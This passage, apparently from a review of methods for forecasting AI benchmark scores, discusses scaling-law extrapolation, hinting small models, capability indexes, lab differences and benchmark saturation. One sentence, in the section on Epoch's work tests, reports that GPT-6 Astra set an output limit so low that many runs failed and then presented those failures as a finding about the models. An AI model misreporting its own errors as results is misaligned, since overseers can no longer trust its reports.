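Two-stage forecasts, which predict loss and then convert it to a score, have an advantage when small models score at chance. These models' loss still changes, so it can be used to fit the first stage, although the second stage needs some models that score above chance. If the forecast fails, the developer can also check whether the error came from the predicted loss or from the conversion to a score.

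### Whether the two results conflict

The finding that only 39% of tasks had predictable trends is compatible with an average miss of two points, because the first figure measures how many tasks were predictable and the second measures the size of the prediction errors.

The Apple team chose well-known benchmarks on which models generally improve with scale. The 46 tasks in the study by Lourie and colleagues included many from BIG-Bench, some of them artificial puzzles such as completing sequences of brackets. Lourie and colleagues also classed S-shaped curves as irregular because they are hard to extrapolate from their flat part, whereas the Apple team's formula is itself S-shaped and might have fitted some of the tasks counted as breakthroughs. Some of the other irregular curves may come from multiple-choice scoring, where the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options can move its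 score in either direction.

Leaving out runs near chance makes a large difference. It is reasonable, but it means the formula applies only once several models have begun to succeed. The models behind the 46 tasks were small, and the largest used about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, roughly where the Apple team's fitting range ended. Some tasks that seemed to have no trend in that data might have been predictable with larger models, but a forecaster who had only the small models would have had nothing to extrapolate.

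The Apple team also kept the data mixture and testing procedure the same within each series, whereas much of the evidence against predictability comes from changing them. Other developers use their own data and training methods, so an outsider can't assume that one lab's curve will fit another lab's next model.

The forecasts also extrapolated over a fairly small increase in compute. In the worked example, 6.7 times as much compute raises a score from 50% to about 64%. An error of two points is small compared with that 14-point rise, but the forecast would not reach a lab's next model if it used ten times the compute. Krajewski and colleagues add that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks, and that they have not worked out calibrated prediction intervals.

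Both results can therefore be right. A developer who keeps the training recipe fixed, has several models that score clearly above chance, and forecasts only one step ahead can often predict a benchmark score to within a few points. But a task picked at random from a large collection may not follow a trend, so forecasters should check for one first.

### Giving small models hints

The most direct attempt to deal with scores near zero makes the benchmark easier. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (November 2026) did this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* by giving models part of the solution. In one version, the model sees the beginning of a worked solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model with the solution in its prompt influences the choice of each token.

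One study used Delphi, an open series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. Without hints, the models' scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until about 10²² FLOPs. When the models were shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7%.

More help turned out to act much like more compute. In its simplest form, the researchers' formula is

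score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with z = β₁ × log₁₀(C) + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the amount of help and the three β constants come from the fit. The full version also has constants for a floor and a ceiling. Suppose that a small model scores 50% with half a solution, so that z is 0. Suppose also that removing the hint lowers z by 4, and that each tenfold increase in compute raises it by 1.5. Without a hint, the small model would score only 2%. A model with a thousand times as much compute would have a z of 0.5 without a hint, and a score of 62%. The forecaster can estimate both effects from small models, because their hinted scores are well above zero.

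The researchers used the version with a stronger model and only Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs to predict the GSM8K score of the 10²³-FLOP model. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was off by 13 points, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

They also tested families of post-trained models on Humanity's Last Exam and on AIME, a mathematics competition, measuring scale by parameter count. Across all the benchmarks and families, the median prediction error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. In the cases that van Adrichem and colleagues present in detail, some models scored zero and others didn't, which is where ordinary extrapolation is weakest. Hints would probably help less on an easier benchmark.

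This is the strongest evidence so far that small models can contain information about a score that is still at zero. Snell and colleagues' finetuning method predicts when a score will rise above chance, while forecasting with hints also predicts how high it will go. However, the formula assumes that a given amount of help is equivalent to the same amount of extra compute at every level of skill, and this held better for some families than for others. Like finetuning, the method needs problems with known solutions.

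### Learning more from each training run

Other methods use more information from a model than its average loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran models on solutions written by people or by stronger models. At each token, the researchers recorded measurements such as whether the solution's next token was among the model's top five predictions. They combined ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 possible proxies for a benchmark score.

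These proxies were tested on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with many saved checkpoints. Data from the first 80,000 training steps was used to predict scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on ordinary loss and 5.5 for one based on compute.

The proxies' record is more mixed than the average suggests, since they gave the best forecast on five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag they missed by 0.3 points, while the other two methods missed by about ten. On OpenBookQA they missed by 6.9 points, and the curve based on compute was almost exactly right. Each figure comes from one checkpoint of one model, so some of the near-perfect forecasts are probably luck. Patel and colleagues have not shown that the same curves hold from one model size to another, which a developer would need to know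 before training a larger model.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* also makes predictions within a run. It trains a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the score histories of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first fifth of a new run, NeuNeu predicts the scores for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curves. Its prediction ranges were designed to contain 80% of the results and contained 77.6%.

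NeuNeu takes as input the probability the model assigns to each of 256,000 tokens, and Hu, Pan and colleagues argue that averaging these into one loss discards useful information. A version given only the earlier benchmark scores did somewhat worse, but it still beat the S-shaped curves on nine of the ten main benchmarks. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from using a benchmark's earlier scores, which those curves ignore. Every method had difficulty with BoolQ, where even NeuNeu missed by more than five points.

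Like Howe's warning sign, both methods work only once a run has started.

### How small the small models can be

In October 2026, Lourie and Cho returned to the problem with two researchers at Meta in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws for loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The results depended mostly on how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as its learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of hyperparameters per model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations, the law was visible but imprecise, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

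Larger models were easier to tune. About 8% of settings brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. A team that tunes carelessly will therefore tend to underestimate its smallest models the most, which distorts the curve used for extrapolation. Thorough searches with 4-million-parameter models are practical, because one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

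Good tuning doesn't make long extrapolations safe. When the researchers repeated the fit on separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, because the estimates of the floor on loss varied so much. This affected their comparison of two places to put the normalization layers, which keep a network's internal values in a stable range. If they assumed a separate floor for each design, the one that did worse in the tests seemed likely to overtake the other at some larger size, but if they assumed a shared floor, it stayed behind. The long-range forecast depended on the assumption about the floor, much as a forecast of a benchmark score depends on the assumed ceiling.

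The paper also limits its method to improving a model while the training text stays the same. Models with equal loss then have similar abilities, but equal loss no longer implies this when the text changes. This makes the method less useful to developers, who often want to know which text to train on.

Patel and colleagues had some success with that problem earlier in the year. DataDecide had trained models of several sizes on 25 different collections of text. Patel and colleagues applied their proxies to the models with only a few million parameters to predict which collections had produced the best billion-parameter models. They ordered more than 85% of the pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. Matching that accuracy by comparing small models' benchmark scores directly would take roughly 10,000 times as much compute. But a ranking is easier to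 get right than a score, and a developer could use one to choose training text without being able to predict whether the resulting model will score 50% or 70%.

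## Scores across developers: the effects of compute, date and lab

Forecasters outside the labs can rarely use fixed-recipe extrapolation, because it requires a series of models that one team trained in the same way. Instead, they have a large, uneven collection of public scores from models that differ in training compute, release date and developer. They have to work out how much each difference affects the scores.

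### Upper limits from thousands of models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from about 5,000 existing models and tested another 2,400. Most were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Many started from the same base model and differed only in post-training, so models with identical training compute could have very different scores.

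The average of such a collection understates what a careful developer could achieve, because it includes many poor attempts. The best score is unreliable because outliers are common. The researchers therefore estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute fall below.

They found the line by penalizing errors unequally. The penalty is 0.98 for each point by which a model's score exceeds the line and 0.02 for each point by which it falls short. Suppose that 100 models have the same compute and five of them lie above the line. Raising the line by one point reduces the penalty for those five by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and increases the penalty for the other 95 by 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the line moves up. If only one model lies above the line, lowering it reduces the total penalty. The two effects balance when two models are above and 98 are below.

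The limit rises with compute, C, along an S-shaped curve:

limit(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + exp(−(a + b × log₁₀ C)))

The curve starts at y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L, and the fit determines all four constants. The table gives the limits at 10²⁴ FLOPs and shows whether limits fitted to earlier models held for later ones.

| Benchmark | Subject | Limit at 10²⁴ FLOPs | Held for later models? |
|---|---|---|---|
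| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56% | Yes |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Mostly |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |

To test this, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the limit in one period and checked it against the next, using only amounts of compute that both periods covered. If the limit had not moved, 98% of the later models would have scored below it. On the first four benchmarks in the table, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%.

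The two points are an error in the share of models below the line, not in the scores themselves. That share can't exceed 100%, so even a line drawn far too high would miss by only two points. The researchers' other measure, the penalty used in the fit, does get worse when the line is too high, and it also stayed stable on these benchmarks. But a flat line that ignored compute did fairly well too. Its share was off by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Most of the later periods were only three months long, and part of the success probably comes from how little changes in that time.

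The 2,400 additional models provide a longer test, because some came out as late as March 2026, a year after the leaderboard closed. The old limits still lay above the best results on most benchmarks, and mathematics was again the main exception. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated limits by model size. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in their data.

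Post-training probably explains much of the difference. On MMLU-Pro, base models already score close to the limit for post-trained ones, while on mathematics they score far below it. A forecaster can therefore rely more on compute for a test of knowledge than for a test of mathematics, where the date matters a great deal.

If developers found a much better recipe, the limit would move up for every amount of compute. Zhang and colleagues note that this would show up as too many new models above the old limit, so the forecaster would learn of it only after the forecast had failed. The method also deliberately sets aside the top 2% of models, or 100 out of 5,000, and a question about the best score concerns one of those.

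### One scale for many benchmarks

Most models have taken only a few of the available tests, and most tests are informative for only a year or two before scores approach the ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with both problems by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (capability − difficulty)))

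A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, s, is higher when a benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty, so a higher s corresponds to a narrower spread of thresholds in the item-threshold model.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared if a third model was scored on benchmarks that overlap with each of theirs. The formula depends only on differences, so they fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

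The table applies the formula to three of their capability estimates. The hard benchmark is invented, with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Estimated capability | WinoGrande, by the formula | Hard benchmark, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 89% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The two steps in capability are nearly equal, at 0.49 and 0.56. On the hard benchmark, the first step adds 13 points and the second adds 49. Steady progress on the common scale can therefore look, on a single test, like slow progress followed by a jump.

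The formula reproduced the real scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It was less reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because almost all scores on them were close to zero. Ho and colleagues think it overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks, which would make forecasts of their scores too low.

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so the method doesn't force the trend to be straight. Ho and colleagues deliberately tested the trend from the least favorable date, September 2024, when reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through long chains of steps, arrived. A forecaster who extended the line that month would have guessed slightly too low because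 of these models.

The research group Epoch AI now publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method with different units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 points. The best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, and has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models.

It is less clear that reasoning models caused the whole acceleration. When Ho and colleagues used a program to search for the break in the trend, the best fit was April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first of these models. The same search wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's measurements of time horizon, which is better evidence of a real change because those measurements come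 from a different set of tasks.

The newer trend has passed one test. Epoch AI fitted it to data from 1 September 2026, in which the latest record was from June. It predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that day, and it scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The test covered only a short period, and existing scores can shift by about a point when Epoch AI adds new data.

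For a record-setting model released on 3 December 2026, the interval runs from 165.2 to 175.0, a width of 9.8 points, or about eight months of progress at the current rate. An interval that wide would correspond to scores from about 30% to 70% on the invented benchmark with a slope of 4, if it were centered on a score of 50%. So an index can follow a smooth trend while the score on one of its benchmarks remains very uncertain.

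### Differences between training recipes

A lab's training recipe affects how much capability it gets from its compute. Ho and colleagues describe the relationship as

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm. The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the recipe. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, comparing only models of the same generation, and got an average of 0.168. Multiplying compute by ten then adds 0.39 units, or about nine points on Epoch AI's index.

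Among the best models, b rose by about 0.30 a year, which means the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain because the three generations gave quite different values of k. The plausible range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold one. If the central estimate is right, better recipes account for slightly more than half of the yearly rise of 0.55.

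Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives recipes an even larger role. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute behind Anthropic's models have usually been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that many used far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

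Outsiders had made this mistake before. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick correcting an article after Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Such errors carry over into forecasts. Suppose an outsider believes a lab's current model used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, when it actually used 10²⁶, and correctly learns that the next one will use 3 × 10²⁶. The outsider would expect no gain from compute. By the formula, the real gain would be about 4.4 points on the index, or nearly four months of progress at the current rate.

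Like GPT-4o and o1, other models have finished pretraining, the first long run on text, with similar losses and then diverged in post-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149).

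Anthropic's index applies the Rosetta Stone method to a mix of internal and public tests, according to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Its score for each of these models is within about two points of Epoch AI's. This agreement suggests that the effect of post-training isn't specific to one company's tests, though the two indexes probably share many public benchmarks and so aren't fully independent.

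Labs also change how they divide their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each new GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOPs of pretraining to continue the pattern. OpenAI had been disappointed with GPT-4.5, its largest model, and made GPT-5 smaller. Extrapolating from the size of earlier GPT models would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's compute, although its index score of 150 was right on the trend.

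### The jump from o3

A new training method can affect scores more than any of these adjustments. Until December 2024, no published score on FrontierMath was above about 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that o3, its second major reasoning model, had solved about a quarter of the problems. Compute would have been a poor guide to this jump, because GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss in Kaplan's article. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have expected o3 to do about as well as GPT-4o.

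OpenAI got the announced score by letting o3 use an unusually large amount of computation on each problem. When Epoch AI tested the version that OpenAI released the following April, it solved only about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computation or a different subset of problems. OpenAI had also tuned the released version for everyday use. The new method therefore produced a large jump, but part of the rise to 25% came from how OpenAI ran the test.

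On Epoch AI's index, o3 is much less of an outlier. It scored 147, about 13 points above the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had solved less than 2% of FrontierMath. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a 13-point rise would lift a score from 2% to about 15%. That slope is an assumption, but the calculation suggests that FrontierMath's difficulty made the jump look more dramatic. The best earlier models were on the flat part of the benchmark's curve, and o3 was far enough ahead to reach the steep part.

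FrontierMath scores then continued to climb. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the benchmark's first three tiers and 88% on the fourth and hardest, according to Epoch AI results reported by the news site ProPakistani. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a fourth-tier score of 98% for the model of that name. One forecaster had guessed that the error rate on that tier was 10%, which would have made a score that high very unlikely, so either the guess was too high or somebody had corrected the answer key.

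The timing of o3 depended on one company's research choices, so the jump resembles a single event. The releases from other developers that followed were more like a trend. DeepSeek released a reasoning model in January 2025, and by the end of March Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher index score than o1, OpenAI's best released model at the time. A forecaster who missed the jump could still have done well by updating their forecasts quickly.

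### The test set-up

A model's score also depends on the scaffold, the computation allowed for each task and the grader. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways to forecast the scores of AI agents. For their main forecasts, they used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score.

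Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a summary of the same work, gives separate forecasts for agents with a basic set-up and for agents whose developers have optimized the scaffold, tools and prompts. The team predicted that at the start of 2026, agents with a basic set-up would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the best agents would score 87%. A forecasting question that does not specify the set-up could therefore have two defensible answers 33 points apart.

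Spending also affected the score of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In the ARC Prize Foundation's tests, the model scored 75.7% within the foundation's usual cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Some developers now publish how long a model took along with its score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. With a limit of 40 minutes for both models, the gap would probably have been wider than seven points.

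Sometimes the model and the scaffold change together, which makes a trend hard to interpret. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents complete at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, but the testers had also given these models a stronger scaffold. Extrapolating the whole rise would assume that scaffolds will keep improving at the same pace. To separate the two effects, the testers would have to run an old model with the new scaffold.

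A stricter grader can lower a score without any change in the model's work. SWE-bench counts a code change as correct if it passes automated tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of some of the projects in the benchmark to review changes that had passed, and they would have merged only about half. METR cautions that the result does not show that the models cannot write acceptable code, because they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would.

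If the share stayed at one half, a model with an automated score of 60% would have a merge rate of about 30%, and raising the automated score to 80% would raise the merge rate only to 40%. A forecast of when AI will pass 50% could therefore be right for the automated score but years too early for the merge rate. Newer benchmarks apply the stricter standard from the start. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, which requires production-quality code, Anthropic reported scores of 29.3% for Fable 5 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*.

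The people who run a benchmark can also change it while a forecast is open. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026. Three days later, the company changed the index's tests, weights and grading, according to The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. The old and new scores are not comparable, so a forecasting question about the index would have to state which version counts.

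### What labs choose to publish

Public scores leave out models that labs have not released. The charts in Kaplan's article include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 points out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A forecaster would have to account for the November model when predicting the capabilities of the best model in existence, but would want to know whether Anthropic planned to release it before including it in a forecast of a public leaderboard.

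Epoch AI's table of index scores has no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available only to selected organizations in April 2026. On Anthropic's internal index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to the public soon afterwards, was only 1.0 point above it. The public record therefore shows a steady trend for a period when the strongest model was about five months ahead of it.

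Developers can also withdraw a model after releasing it. ProPakistani reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 after a directive from the US government. The model's scores were already public, but the answer to a forecasting question about the best available model might have changed overnight.

Missing scores also affect the Rosetta Stone method, because labs choose many of the tests they report. If labs tend to leave out benchmarks on which a model does badly, the method will overestimate that model's capability. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some of the tests itself.

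### What an aggregate hides

Two models can have the same index score and very different abilities. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. Lee shows that Astra trails by 164 to 167 on a version of the index that uses only software engineering benchmarks. The gap can be much wider on a single test. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were within two points of each other on the main index, but on SWE-Bench Pro, another programming benchmark, Fable 5 scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 58.6%, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*.

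Some of these differences follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their index scores implied, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did the reverse. A forecaster could account for such patterns with a separate adjustment for each lab on each type of test, as long as the lab's priorities stay the same.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It grades the outputs by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 65% means that the output met 65% of the requirements, not that the model completed 65% of the tasks, and every output would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer,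 then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

In that October 2026 round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes the November round, which included their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra and 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two newer models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. None of the six models in the test met the employee standard.

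A forecaster who had only the index scores would have expected a tie. However, people graded the work by hand, and the October test had only five categories of task, so a 17-point difference is weaker evidence than it would be on a benchmark with thousands of questions. Results also depend on the choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

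Epoch AI removed the task of making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful, but it lowers the average score and makes progress look slower than it is, which would also mislead someone extrapolating the scores.

### Averages and the best score

Some differences between labs matter much less when scores are averaged. Suppose five labs' scores vary independently around 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of the five has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, while the best of the five is typically about 66%. A forecaster who uses a typical lab's score to predict the best one will therefore guess too low, though the gap is fairly predictable if the number of labs and the spread between their scores stay the same.

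A new method at one lab can raise the best score much more than the average. If five labs all score 2% and one of them jumps to 25%, the best score rises to 25% but the average rises only to 6.6%. Scores on FrontierMath changed in roughly this way in December 2024. Most questions about benchmarks are about the best score, so their answers depend much more on a single lab's decisions than answers to questions about typical models do.

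The best score is less sensitive to one lab's failure. In early August 2026, Fable 5 had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, at 162.5, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7. Without Fable 5, the record would have been less than a point lower. On SWE-Bench Pro, where Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by more than 20 points, the record could have been much lower without it.

Epoch AI's table also shows that OpenAI made ten of the thirteen models that set records on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. Other labs took three and a half months to beat o1, about the same time to beat GPT-5, and less than seven weeks to beat GPT-5.5 Pro. So whether one particular lab released its model on time has mattered fairly little for questions about the index a year ahead, though it could decide the answer to a question with a deadline next month.

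These gaps may understate how much the field depended on OpenAI, because its rivals could learn from its work. If OpenAI had never released o1, other labs might have taken longer to train their own reasoning models.

Taking the best score also selects for lucky measurements. If ten models would each score 60% on unlimited questions, and chance moves each result by about 3 points, the highest score will be about 65% on average. On a fresh set of questions, that model's expected score would still be 60%. A trend fitted only to record scores therefore includes some of this luck. To check whether the recent acceleration depends on such choices, Epoch AI prepared its data in several ways, including one version with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

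## Leaderboard studies: how benchmarks saturate

A benchmark is saturated when its best models score near the ceiling and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Luck affects a record score most when several models are close together at the top, which is common on an aging benchmark. Most forecasting questions name a single benchmark, which may saturate before the question closes.

### Why scores slow down near the top

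Suppose 25 of a benchmark's 500 items have faulty answer keys that reject every correct answer, so a flawless model scores 95%. When a model scores 50%, the faulty items account for a tenth of its 250 failures. At 90%, they account for half of its 50 failures. If a lab then halves the model's real errors, the score rises by only 2.5 points, well short of a straight-line forecast.

Differences between models also become hard to detect. On 500 items, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points if the models' errors are independent. The 2.5 points gained by halving the real errors could easily be due to chance.

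### A study of 60 benchmarks

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks to find out how common saturation is. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model might still score higher. Human performance isn't part of the definition, because models can still differ after they pass it.

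The researchers went through 61 reports that major developers had published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a reasonably current leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, such as multilingual tests. For each one they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff)

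saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, and n_eff is the effective number of test items. The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or more and very high at 0.9 or more. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 with very high saturation.

That result depends heavily on n_eff, which by default is the square root of the real number of items. The researchers chose this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want test size to dominate the index.

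A benchmark with 400 items has an effective size of 20. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 86%, the standard error is √((0.09 + 0.1204) / 20), or 0.103. The gap of 0.04 is then 0.39 standard errors, and the index is 0.86, which is high. If all 400 items were counted, the standard error would be 0.023, the same gap would be 1.74 standard errors, and the index would be 0.05, which is low.

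The same thing happens to the paper's own examples. The last column here is a recalculation from its published figures:

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Default index | Index with all items counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | under 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | under 0.01 |
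| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |

Akhtar and colleagues report that only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category when every item counts. They point out that the order barely changes (rank correlation 0.92) and that most benchmarks that change category move to a neighboring one. This is a fair defense of the ranking but not of the headline figure, "29 of 60", because that figure is the number of benchmarks above a cutoff, and counting every item lowers every index.

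Counting every item would also give the wrong answer, because it would understate saturation. If five models were equally good and their errors were independent, chance alone would typically put about 1.6 standard errors between the first and the fifth, giving an index of about 0.07. A cutoff of 0.7 would miss this kind of saturation almost entirely. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a difference of five questions, which few people would call low saturation. On large tests, the default overstates saturation. With 10,000 items and top scores of 90% and 87.5%, the default index is 0.73, even though the gap is more than five real standard errors and almost certainly not due to chance.

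So the study is good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, and weak evidence that about half of them are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to a benchmark's true ceiling, which is half of the definition. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of each ceiling, so they used the best observed score, even if it was low. The top models on LiveBench were almost tied at about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, but LiveBench still has one of the highest indexes. Some of the 29 benchmarks may be like FrontierMath before o3, when the best models all scored near 2%.

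### What goes with saturation

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had an index of 0.7 or more, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years. This trend was not statistically significant. If each age group had about 20 benchmarks, a difference of 12 points would be less than one standard error. Age was one of the two most consistent factors when all the properties were fitted together, but a fit with more than a dozen properties and only 60 benchmarks is easy to overinterpret.

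The other consistent factor was test size, with larger tests less saturated. Part of this effect comes from the formula. With top scores of 90% and 86%, the default index is 0.86 for 400 items and 0.47 for 10,000, even if the models behave the same on both. The advice to write more items is still sound, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

The paper found no effect from hiding the test data and treats this as a rejection of the idea that private tests last longer. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so even a large benefit from secrecy would have been nearly impossible to detect. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

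Akhtar and colleagues found that multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English ones, but the multilingual benchmarks were also 16 months younger on average. Their comparison of multiple-choice and open-ended tests is better evidence, because there were about 30 of each and they were of similar age. They found no meaningful difference between the two formats. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age.

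### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred measure of programming ability for 18 months. It is derived from SWE-bench, which came out in 2023 and has 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects (Willison 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A model receives a project's code and a description of a real issue, and has to write a fix. Hidden tests then check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.

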